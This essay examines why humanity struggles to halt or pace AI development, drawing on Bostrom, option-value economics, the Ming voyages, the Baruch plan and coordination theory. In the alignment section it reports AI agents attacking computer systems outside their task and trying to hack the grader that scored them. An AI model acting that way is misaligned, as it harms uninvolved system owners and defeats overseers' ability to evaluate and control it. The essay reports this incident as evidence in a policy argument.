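# Why humanity finds it hard to halt AI development: many decision-makers, untrustworthy actors and only one try

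## The argument in outline, and who builds advanced AI

Some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think humanity should stop building it, or at least slow down, but will find this very hard. They attribute the difficulty more to the number of decision-makers than to the technology. One person who understood the danger could stop, but several companies and two rival superpowers would first have to agree, and some of them might break the agreement. And if nobody could recover from the worst outcome, people could not learn how to stop by trial and error.

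In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A child who finds an undetonated bomb should put it down gently, back out of the room and fetch an adult. But the world contains "not one child but many", each with a separate trigger, and Bostrom thinks the chance that all of them will find the sense to put it down is almost negligible. There is also no adult to fetch. He does not conclude that people should despair, and he allows that the explosion might be many decades away.

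Bostrom's image of a child with a bomb fits AI development only in part. The child presses the button out of silliness, to see what happens, and gains nothing by it, whereas AI developers expect to gain a great deal and expect the rest of the world to gain too. Taken literally, the image also assumes that there is no safe way to press the trigger, since a bomb can only explode. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, rejects this part of the comparison. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and holds that the size of the risk depends on how people build it.

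Bostrom later made the point more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He suggests that at some level of technology, civilisation becomes extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning weak policing, weak global governance and many actors with diverse motives. His examples include do-it-yourself biology and weapons that reward whoever strikes first.

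### The premises

Writers put the argument in different ways. Spelled out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. A single decision-maker who controlled all AI development and saw the danger could stop.
2. No such decision-maker exists. Many people, firms and states share the decision.
3. Rivalry pushes them on, because each fears what will happen if another gets there first.
4. One willing builder is enough to bring the danger about, whatever the others do.
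5. Some of the parties would break a promise to stop.
6. The worst failure would leave nobody able to try again.
7. So the rules against it must work before the failure happens, and without full trust among the parties.

People dispute every line of this, the conclusion included.

Rivalry, the lone willing builder and the broken promise are separate ways for a halt to fail, and any one of them might be enough. Proof that the United States and China are not really racing would not rule out a third party who would build anyway. The claim that nobody could try again makes a halt more important to arrange, but no harder. Without that claim, an easy reply to the others would be that societies often regulate a dangerous technology after its first accidents, and often survive the delay.

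Some objections concern particular premises. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that a race would be extremely dangerous, but they judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and want the United States to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, talk of rivalry helps create the rivalry.

Other objections challenge the list's unstated assumption that stopping would be good. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. An older objection is that people will learn how to control advanced AI by working on AI, so any delay in that work would also delay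 learning how to control it.

One early objection was that the dangers of AI were too distant to work on, and it has weakened as they have come much closer. *Superintelligence 29*, the last post of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, presented a version of it alongside the book's final chapter. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared work on preventing AI from "turning evil" to work on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a real problem in hundreds of years but which nobody could usefully work on yet.

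### Superintelligence, alignment and the ways of slowing down

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, which would only match the most competent humans at most such tasks. They write that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Those who hold the argument's final premises find them plausible much more because of the prospect of superintelligence than because of any model now on sale.

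Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when nobody can check or correct it. It is distinct from ability, as an incident from 2026 shows. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic's main US rival, attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. They did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, though no worse aligned, could have done catastrophic damage.

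Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. AI helps engineers write better training software, the better software yields a more capable model, and that model is more help with the next round. Rendall and colleagues note that this loop may also run through hardware, if AI helps to design better chips and produce more of them. If each round is faster or larger than the one before, the result would be what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence might follow soon after human-level AI. Whether the rounds would grow like that is an open question. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues answer that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change much. This objection is strong when applied to the economy but weaker for software research, where a new idea can go into the next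 training run without a new factory.

People who agree that AI is moving too fast often disagree about whether to halt, pause or pace it. A halt stops advanced AI development with no set end, and a pause stops it for a time. Pacing lets it continue at a limited speed. Amodei, who argues for pacing, says it "does not mean halting model training"; companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. The two positions rest on different estimates of how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it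 would take many years to make the risk very small.

### The actors in December 2026

The argument's strength depends on who can build the most capable models and how many of them there are. In the United States, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists three companies that began as AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four technology giants that build their own models (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). It describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If only those three mattered, a halt would require only the consent of their boards or an act of Congress.

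In China, by contrast, Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, among them Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad. Some of the companies have unusual origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, and by the end of that month it had reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though a place there probably reflects popularity and price as much as ability. Gul regards this dispersion as a national strength, since China has "no single point of failure". It also means that no single company could halt Chinese development by agreeing to stop, though a government with enough power over all the companies might be able to halt it.

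Many of the Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anybody with enough hardware can then run the model and alter it. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer shut the model down, as it could if it had kept the model on its own computers.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a common index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model, whose maker keeps the weights private, first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and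 was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

Other estimates of the gap are longer. Amodei, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months. The estimates may differ partly because Raschka can compare only publicly available models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The estimates range from roughly three months to a year, so if the US halted and China did not, another developer would reach the leaders' level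 within months. It might take somewhat longer if the followers depend on the leaders. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and it helps less once the better models stop improving.

A lead of a few months may also be worth more than it used to be. Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI contributes to this work at Anthropic. The company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of categories. Its model Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation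 on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, AI was at least a collaborator on over 90 percent of the work, and Claude led about 26 percent, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

Recursive self-improvement has therefore begun, though people are still involved. The 26 percent is a share of tasks and does not measure speed. If humans remain the slow part of the other tasks, research as a whole may accelerate much less than the jump from 1 to 26 percent suggests. But a change of that size in six months leaves little time to negotiate a treaty before AI can improve itself without people.

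Developers need chips, and the main US supplier, Nvidia, sells to many of them and also builds its own models. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants it to continue. Ahmed lists those controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, along with China's immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. Chips look like the natural place to enforce a halt because they are physical and few companies can make them. Relying on Nvidia alone would be risky, though, since Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips.

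Developers also now need enormous sums of money. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced on November 30 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. This was the one recent test of how investors respond to delay, and one would expect them to punish it because they want growth. The rise is weak evidence that they would accept a halt, since it covers only one morning's trading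 and a much smaller delay.

Governments could in principle overrule everybody else. In September 2026 President Trump gathered the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House to sign a one-page accord on AI safety. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Trump described it as "morally binding", and Basu reads it as formalised self-regulation. Amodei signed and called it only "a start"; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the job as done. No Chinese developer signed. The White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded, but cooperation between the two governments had not gone much further. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in early October, soon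 after a summit with Xi Jinping at which the two sides had made some progress.

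## What a single decision-maker could do

The argument begins with a unified decision-maker, an imagined single agent that controls all AI development and can carry out whatever it decides. No such agent exists, and few people would want one. The idea is useful for comparison because any problem that would remain under a unified decision-maker is not caused by the number of companies and states.

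The closest concept in the literature to a single decision-maker is the singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world government, a worldwide dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everybody follows because its followers favour one another. It can contain as much disagreement as a liberal democracy. Bostrom groups these arrangements together because any of them could solve global coordination problems.

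Unlike a singleton, a unified decision-maker would need to control only AI and could leave taxes and borders to existing states. It would also be more unified than a singleton, with a single set of beliefs and aims. A world government would fall short of this if its ministries quarrelled over AI, or if a laboratory hid from its inspectors. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI would also fall short, because it could stop its own work but might not be able to keep newcomers out. A consensus among all developers might also halt development, but only while every developer remained convinced.

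### The value of waiting

Would a unified decision-maker that saw the danger stop? Economists have a theory of when to put off a choice that nobody can undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one version in 1974, and Claude Henry published another the same year. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners do not know how much future Parisians will value the forests, so they are tempted to base the decision on an average figure. Henry proved that planners who do this will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

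Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple two-period version of the reasoning. Let K be the later benefit of keeping land wild and D the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. A planner who settles everything today can expect at most the larger of the two averages, max(E[K], E[D]). A planner who leaves the land alone, learns the facts and then chooses can expect the average of whichever turns out larger, E[max(K, D)]. The second figure is never smaller than the first and is usually larger. The difference is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

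The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if the information proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Waiting, and then clearing the forest for farmland, is worth 140 either way. If both cases are equally likely, promising to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average, while waiting to find out and then choosing is worth 230. Option value is therefore a reason to avoid both a permanent ban and going ahead at once, so a planner who cared about it would pause AI development rather than end it permanently.

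Waiting has this value only if the planner learns something in the meantime. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes knowledge that arrives independently of the project from knowledge that people can get only by going ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without felling it, but an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off California. When the knowledge comes only from development, the case for doing some development gets stronger.

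Some AI safety research is theoretical, and some requires experiments on capable models. But those experiments can be done on a much smaller scale than full AI development. A single decision-maker could build a system slightly more capable than today's, study it for as long as it liked, and only then decide whether to build the next one.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that safe advanced AI is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The risk of catastrophe is 20 percent today, and safety research cuts it by a tenth of its current size each year. Each year of delay costs 1 percent of the value, because people go without the benefits. The expected value of building after t years is then

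100 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9^t) × 0.99^t

Building now is worth 80. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 18 percent and raises the value to about 81.2. The value peaks at about 84.3 after eight years, when the risk has fallen to 8.6 percent. After that, cutting the remaining risk by a tenth adds less value than the 1 percent lost by waiting another year. The exact timing matters little, because any wait between five and twelve years gives a value within one point of the peak.

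The result depends heavily on the numbers, as a few changes show:

| Risk now | Yearly fall in the risk | Yearly cost of delay | Value of building now | Best wait | Value after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 80 | 8 years | 84.3 |
| 5% | 10% | 1% | 95 | none | 95 |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 50 | 17 years | 77.3 |
| 20% | 1% | 1% | 80 | none | 80 |
| 20% | 50% | 1% | 80 | 4 years | 94.9 |
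| 20% | 10% | 3% | 80 | none | 80 |

So even a single planner with no rivals should build at once if the risk is already low, if research barely reduces it, or if delay would lose a lot of value. In the fourth row, the planner should build despite a 20 percent risk because waiting hardly lowers it, so the planner would face nearly the same gamble next year and would have lost a year's benefits. This holds only because the example gives no value to a world without advanced AI. If that world is worth more than 80, the planner should not take a 20 percent risk.

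A fallback also makes information valuable. Nobody has a test that shows for certain whether an AI is safe, but suppose a year of testing could do so, and that the world without the AI is worth 50. The planner would test, build the AI in the 80 percent of cases where it passed, and otherwise leave the world as it is. This plan is worth 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 50 = 89.2, a higher value than eight years of steady research could achieve.

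### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom (2026), who earlier compared humanity to children with a bomb, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, on some assumptions, a planner should wait only briefly before launching superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that if superintelligence went well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true of any risk below about 97 percent. The threshold depends on the size of the gain in lifespan, and it drops to 33 percent if superintelligence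 would add only 20 years.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include the example above, a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, but the best wait there is 8.1 months instead of eight years. If people care less about the distant future, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the best wait is 2.6 years.

Most of the gap between eight months and eight years comes from the assumed death rate during the delay. Bostrom models 40 remaining years of life as a constant one in 40 chance of dying each year, so each year of delay means that 2.5 percent of the people who might have been saved die. This gives the right average lifespan, but it puts too many of the deaths in the first few years. By his own figure, 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 1 percent of the world's population, though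 the rate would rise as the people now alive grew older. With a death rate of 1 percent, and everything else in his undiscounted model unchanged, the best wait would again be more than eight years. His result for this case is therefore much less robust than the surgery analogy suggests. He is still right that waiting would do little harm if hardly anybody died in the meantime, and that many people do.

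He also drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers may learn slowly until they have a system that could become superintelligent, very fast once they can study it, and then slowly again. In that case the best plan is often to build the system quickly and pause just before launch, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan resembles Fisher and Hanemann's exploratory well on a very large scale. It works only if the finished system can do little harm before anybody launches it. In 2026, agents attacked computers outside their task although nobody had decided to release them against those computers, which is a reason to doubt that this condition holds.

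Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. The reading has some basis, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the ideal planner would reach advanced AI sooner than it would otherwise arrive. But Bostrom denies that the analysis by itself implies any policy. He also excludes future generations from it, and notes his earlier finding that when they are included, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

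### What unity removes and what it leaves

A single decision-maker could wait without worrying that somebody else would build first, and without having to verify anyone's promises. It also could not free-ride, because it would both bear the burden of delay and get the added safety. Given the same numbers, a single decision-maker would do better to wait eight years, but two rivals can both end up building early.

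*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company whose regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling and that development will take at most a year longer than at full speed. The time limit exists only because a rival would otherwise catch up. In the main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, full-speed development would take 18 months, so the company has 30 months in all. Without any protection, the monthly risk from its final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve that risk nearly six times, which takes at least 17.2 months if it uses all the company's computing power.

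If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. A unified decision-maker could take that long. The gains might be large. When Gan has the company do safety research first and then repeat its full-speed schedule, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. However, the 75 percent is an assumption of the scenario, as is most of what follows from it.

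A single planner still would not know how productive safety research is. Gan calls this the central unknown, and nobody has measured it. A planner that thought research was going well might stop waiting too soon. One that thought it hopeless might build at once, as in the fourth row of the table, or never build at all. A pause also would not make existing systems safe. Gan separates the danger of creating a stronger model from the danger of using a model of a given strength, and the second danger continues through any pause.

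A single planner might also have bad judgement or bad motives. The first premise assumes that the unified decision-maker sees the danger, but real leaders sometimes ignore danger when they badly want something. They may also gain more from a gamble than everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier treatment of the same trade-off, found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick do better if the launch comes early, because they have less time to wait for a safer one. If a single ruler controlled AI, an 80-year-old would therefore have much more reason to launch early than a 40-year-old.

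### The Ming voyages

There are few historical examples of a central authority giving up a powerful technology. An often-cited one is the Ming court in China, which sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages between 1405 and 1433, as far as Arabia and East Africa, and then stopped. In the popular account, a unified empire could abandon ocean exploration with one decision, while Europe could not, because an explorer whom one king refused could ask another.

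The court changed its mind about the voyages several times. In 1421 lightning burned down three new palace halls, and the Yongle emperor took this as a warning from Heaven and invited criticism. Officials complained about the cost of the voyages, and he suspended them. He then imprisoned people who had opposed his projects, and ordered another voyage in 1424. He died that year, and his son cancelled the voyages on taking the throne. His grandson revived them in 1430, just after the death of the minister who had strongly opposed them and had run the empire's finances for three decades. In 1435 an eight-year-old inherited the throne, and the officials who governed in his name ended the voyages for good. They abolished naval posts and had the seagoing ships broken up or rebuilt as boats that could not sail the open sea.

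Historians disagree about why. Many point to the enormous expense, and others to Confucian ideology or the Mongol threat on the northern frontier. A more recent explanation is a dispute over money between the emperor and his officials, who had to pay for the voyages with government money while the emperor's eunuchs kept the proceeds for the court. The original purpose of the voyages is also uncertain. The teaching journal Education About Asia lists a show of military strength, trade, a search for allies against the Timurid Empire, and foreign recognition for an emperor who had seized the throne.

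If the struggle over money is the right explanation, the Ming court is a poor example of a unified decision-maker. One ruler had the last word, but the court still behaved like two parties, and the outcome depended on which was stronger at the time. The final halt lasted largely because the officials destroyed the means of starting again. That is probably the most useful part of the story for AI, where the equivalent would be to dismantle data centres or stop making advanced chips.

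The comparison is weak in other ways. The officials who stopped the voyages thought them wasteful, so stopping saved them money, whereas halting AI would mean giving up something most of the people involved expect to be hugely valuable. The court also stopped only its own fleets. Private Chinese merchants kept sailing abroad, and Portuguese ships reached India in 1498.

### Too much power in one place

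The most serious objection to a unified decision-maker is that it might be a tyrant, or become one. Bostrom warns in his note on singletons that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When one state among many ruins its economy, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. Bostrom observes that none of these checks would help under a bad singleton. With good enough surveillance, a singleton might prevent any internal challenge and last forever.

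A unified decision-maker could plausibly control only AI while AI is one industry among many. But an agency with the world's only superintelligence could probably acquire a singleton's other powers whenever it wanted, so the limit would depend on its goodwill or on how its founders had designed it. The agency might also need intrusive powers to keep others from building AI in secret. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, since enforcing the pause might push the future "in a more totalitarian direction".

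The theory of option value also applies to creating a world authority. A permanent one would be an irreversible choice, made before anyone knew how it would behave. This is a reason to prefer an authority that its members could dissolve, or one whose mandate expired unless they renewed it. But such an authority would protect less reliably against dangerous AI, because its members might dissolve it when it tried to restrain them.

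### Could people create one on purpose?

Bostrom thinks that life originating on Earth will more likely than not come under a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states to nation states and international organisations. That trend took thousands of years, so it is weak evidence about what could happen before superintelligence arrives. He also mentions faster routes. A group with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep everyone else from catching up, but trying to get such a lead is what would make a race dangerous. A catastrophe might persuade states to unite, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but only if humanity survived it.

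One bold attempt to put a dangerous technology under a single authority began in January 1946, when the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, to plan the international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and strongly influenced by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would not work. If each nation ran its own uranium enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess whether a nation intended to make fuel or bombs, and its rivals would assume the worst. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself, while nations could still do the safe work. Inspectors would then have a much easier job, because any enrichment plant run by a nation would be a violation, whatever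 its purpose.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch toughened it by demanding sure punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days that states should first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out the controls. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American version by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

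Each side had proposed an order of events that would leave the other exposed. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would destroy their bombs in return for a promise. Historians still disagree about whether Baruch's demands made the plan fail or whether it never had a chance, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and was unlikely to let foreign inspectors roam the country. Either way, the rivals needed an authority because they did not trust each other, but the plan required them to trust each other during the transition to it. They faced this problem even in favourable conditions, when only one country had bombs and the whole world knew what they had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

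Some people want a similar authority for AI. The mildest proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory, in which countries would pool their money and researchers. Without restrictions on everybody else, it would add one more competitor. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development and share the benefits. The three did not try to show that such a moratorium was politically feasible. A treaty limiting what each country could build would require less of governments than merging their projects.

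The critics who most want a halt do not think a joint project would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the book's website, compares an international project to a collaboration of alchemists, who would fail to turn lead into gold whether they worked together or alone. It also warns that the officials in charge might have to refuse thousands of tempting research proposals over decades, without a single exception, while scientists promised them a cure for cancer.

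Its evidence for the second worry is two disasters from 1986. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test after three earlier attempts had failed, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three postponements. In each case one organisation was in charge and no rival was about to overtake it, yet people took a terrible risk because another delay would have been embarrassing. The disasters illustrate that unity does not prevent bad judgement, but they are poor evidence for the page's half-serious rule that people can stand only three delays. NASA had launched another shuttle, Columbia, earlier in the same month as Challenger after more than three postponements, and it returned safely.

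The comparison with alchemists assumes that researchers could not learn to align superintelligence in the time a joint project would give them, which is the point in dispute. In Bostrom's tables, the best time to launch depends heavily on how fast research reduces the risk. If the risk today is 99 percent and research cuts it by only 1 percent of its size each year, the planner in his undiscounted model should wait about 35 years, even though the model ignores future generations. At 10 percent a year the wait is about 16 years, and if research makes no progress, the planner should never launch. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to build superintelligence eventually, but they would first invest in making adult humans more intelligent, and they do not expect an international laboratory to succeed with today's researchers.

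## Why many people do not decide as one

Nobody controls all AI development, so a halt would need many people to decide on it together. Rivalry, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason they do not. Even people who want the same thing and would gain nothing by cheating one another can fail to reach a decision, or fail to act on one they have reached.

### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group counts as an agent. On their account, an agent has beliefs about the world, has goals, and can act on those goals according to its beliefs. Their simplest example is a small robot that rolls around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A group such as a company can also meet these conditions. Its board sets a budget, its staff carry it out, and the company stays committed to it even if half the board resigns.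 A crowd running out of a burning theatre does not meet them, even though everyone in it wants to escape.

A group counts as an agent if it has a procedure for turning its members' views into a single view and keeping that view consistent enough to act on. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government are group agents by this standard, if sometimes muddled ones, but the AI industry and humanity are not. It is therefore misleading to say that humanity has decided to build superintelligence, since nobody has asked humanity as a whole and it has no procedure for answering.

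### The discursive dilemma

Having a procedure for making decisions may not be enough for a group to decide as one. Suppose a council of three decides by majority whether to halt AI development. All three agree that they should halt if and only if the next system is dangerous and nobody would break the halt. A believes both conditions are met. B thinks the system is dangerous but expects someone to break the halt. C thinks nobody would break the halt but doesn't think the system is dangerous.

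| | The next system is dangerous | A halt would hold | The council should halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reason for a halt has the support of two of the three members, but two of the three reject the halt. The council's majority views therefore contradict the rule that every member accepts, though no member is irrational. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had earlier described the same pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that any method of combining members' views will sometimes produce inconsistent or incomplete group judgements if it gives members equal weight, treats every proposition alike and accepts whatever consistent views the members hold.

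The council can avoid this problem by relaxing one of those requirements. It could vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, which would lead to a halt. Or it could vote only on the conclusion, and carry on without an agreed explanation. Suppose each member has a 70 percent chance of being right about each reason, with every judgment independent of the others. If a halt is the right decision, voting on the reasons produces one 61 percent of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 49 percent. If the system is dangerous but a halt would not hold, voting on the reasons produces a futile halt 17 percent of the time, against 11 percent for voting on the conclusion. So a council that is more afraid of missing a necessary halt than of ordering a useless one should vote on the reasons. B and C would then have to accept a halt that they both think is a mistake, and either of them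 could prevent it by voting dishonestly.

Real disputes about AI only partly fit this example. Many people hold B's position, but C's is rarer, because people who see no danger in AI seldom argue that a halt would be easy to enforce. Without C, most of the council would doubt that a halt could hold, and its refusal would be consistent. B's doubt is still odd, because whether a halt would hold depends partly on how many people like B support it.

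### Common knowledge

If each person will support a halt only when enough others do, each has to guess what the others expect. Guessing is easiest when the relevant facts are common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that people who all know the relevant facts can still fail to coordinate if those facts are not common knowledge.

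In a version of his game, Ann and Bob each run an AI laboratory, trust each other, and want to halt together if the next system is dangerous. Halting together when it is dangerous is worth 1 to each of them, carrying on is worth 0, and whoever halts alone loses 2. The system is probably safe, and only Ann can find out whether it is. If she discovers a danger, her computer automatically emails Bob's. Bob's computer confirms, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. On average the computers send a hundred messages.

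If Bob receives nothing, he carries on, since most likely there is no danger and Ann is carrying on too. Suppose Ann has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message or Bob's confirmation got lost. Her message is slightly more likely to be the lost one, at 50.25 percent, because Bob's computer could confirm only a message that arrived. If her message got lost, Bob is carrying on. Halting would therefore bring her at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.5, so she does better to carry on. If Bob has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, he can reason about Ann in the same way. The argument repeats at every step, so neither ever halts, even after a thousand messages have got through.

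Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that a real player who had seen 17 messages would still hold back, and most people do not reason through dozens of steps. The argument also requires that a party loses at least about as much by halting alone as it gains from a joint halt, so anything that reduces that loss also makes it easier to halt together. But people do seem to care how they learned something as well as what they learned. In experiments that Kyle Thomas and colleagues published in 2014, participants played merchants who could earn more by working together, but only if both chose to. They chose to work together much more often after a loudspeaker had announced the good terms than after a messenger had told them privately, even if the messenger added that the partner knew too.

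People may also be wrong about each other's opinions. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold another. They keep quiet, so the others don't learn what they really think. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found in 2022 that 66 to 80 percent of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average American estimated that support at 37 to 43 percent.

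Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change what they do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) studied young married men in Riyadh, most of whom approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did too. When the researchers told them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23 to 32 percent. That is a large effect for one piece of information, but about two-thirds of the men still did not sign their wives up.

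Something similar may happen inside AI companies. A researcher who is frightened by the pace of work might see colleagues working calmly and conclude that they know something reassuring. The colleagues might be frightened too, and draw the same conclusion about the researcher. Nobody has measured how common this is.

### Slow institutions

Even a group with a decision procedure and clear preferences may take too long to decide. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. In four years, AI models had gone from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading developers' code, while Congress can spend several years on one law. Amodei grants that governments often have good reason to be slow, because they hold grave powers.

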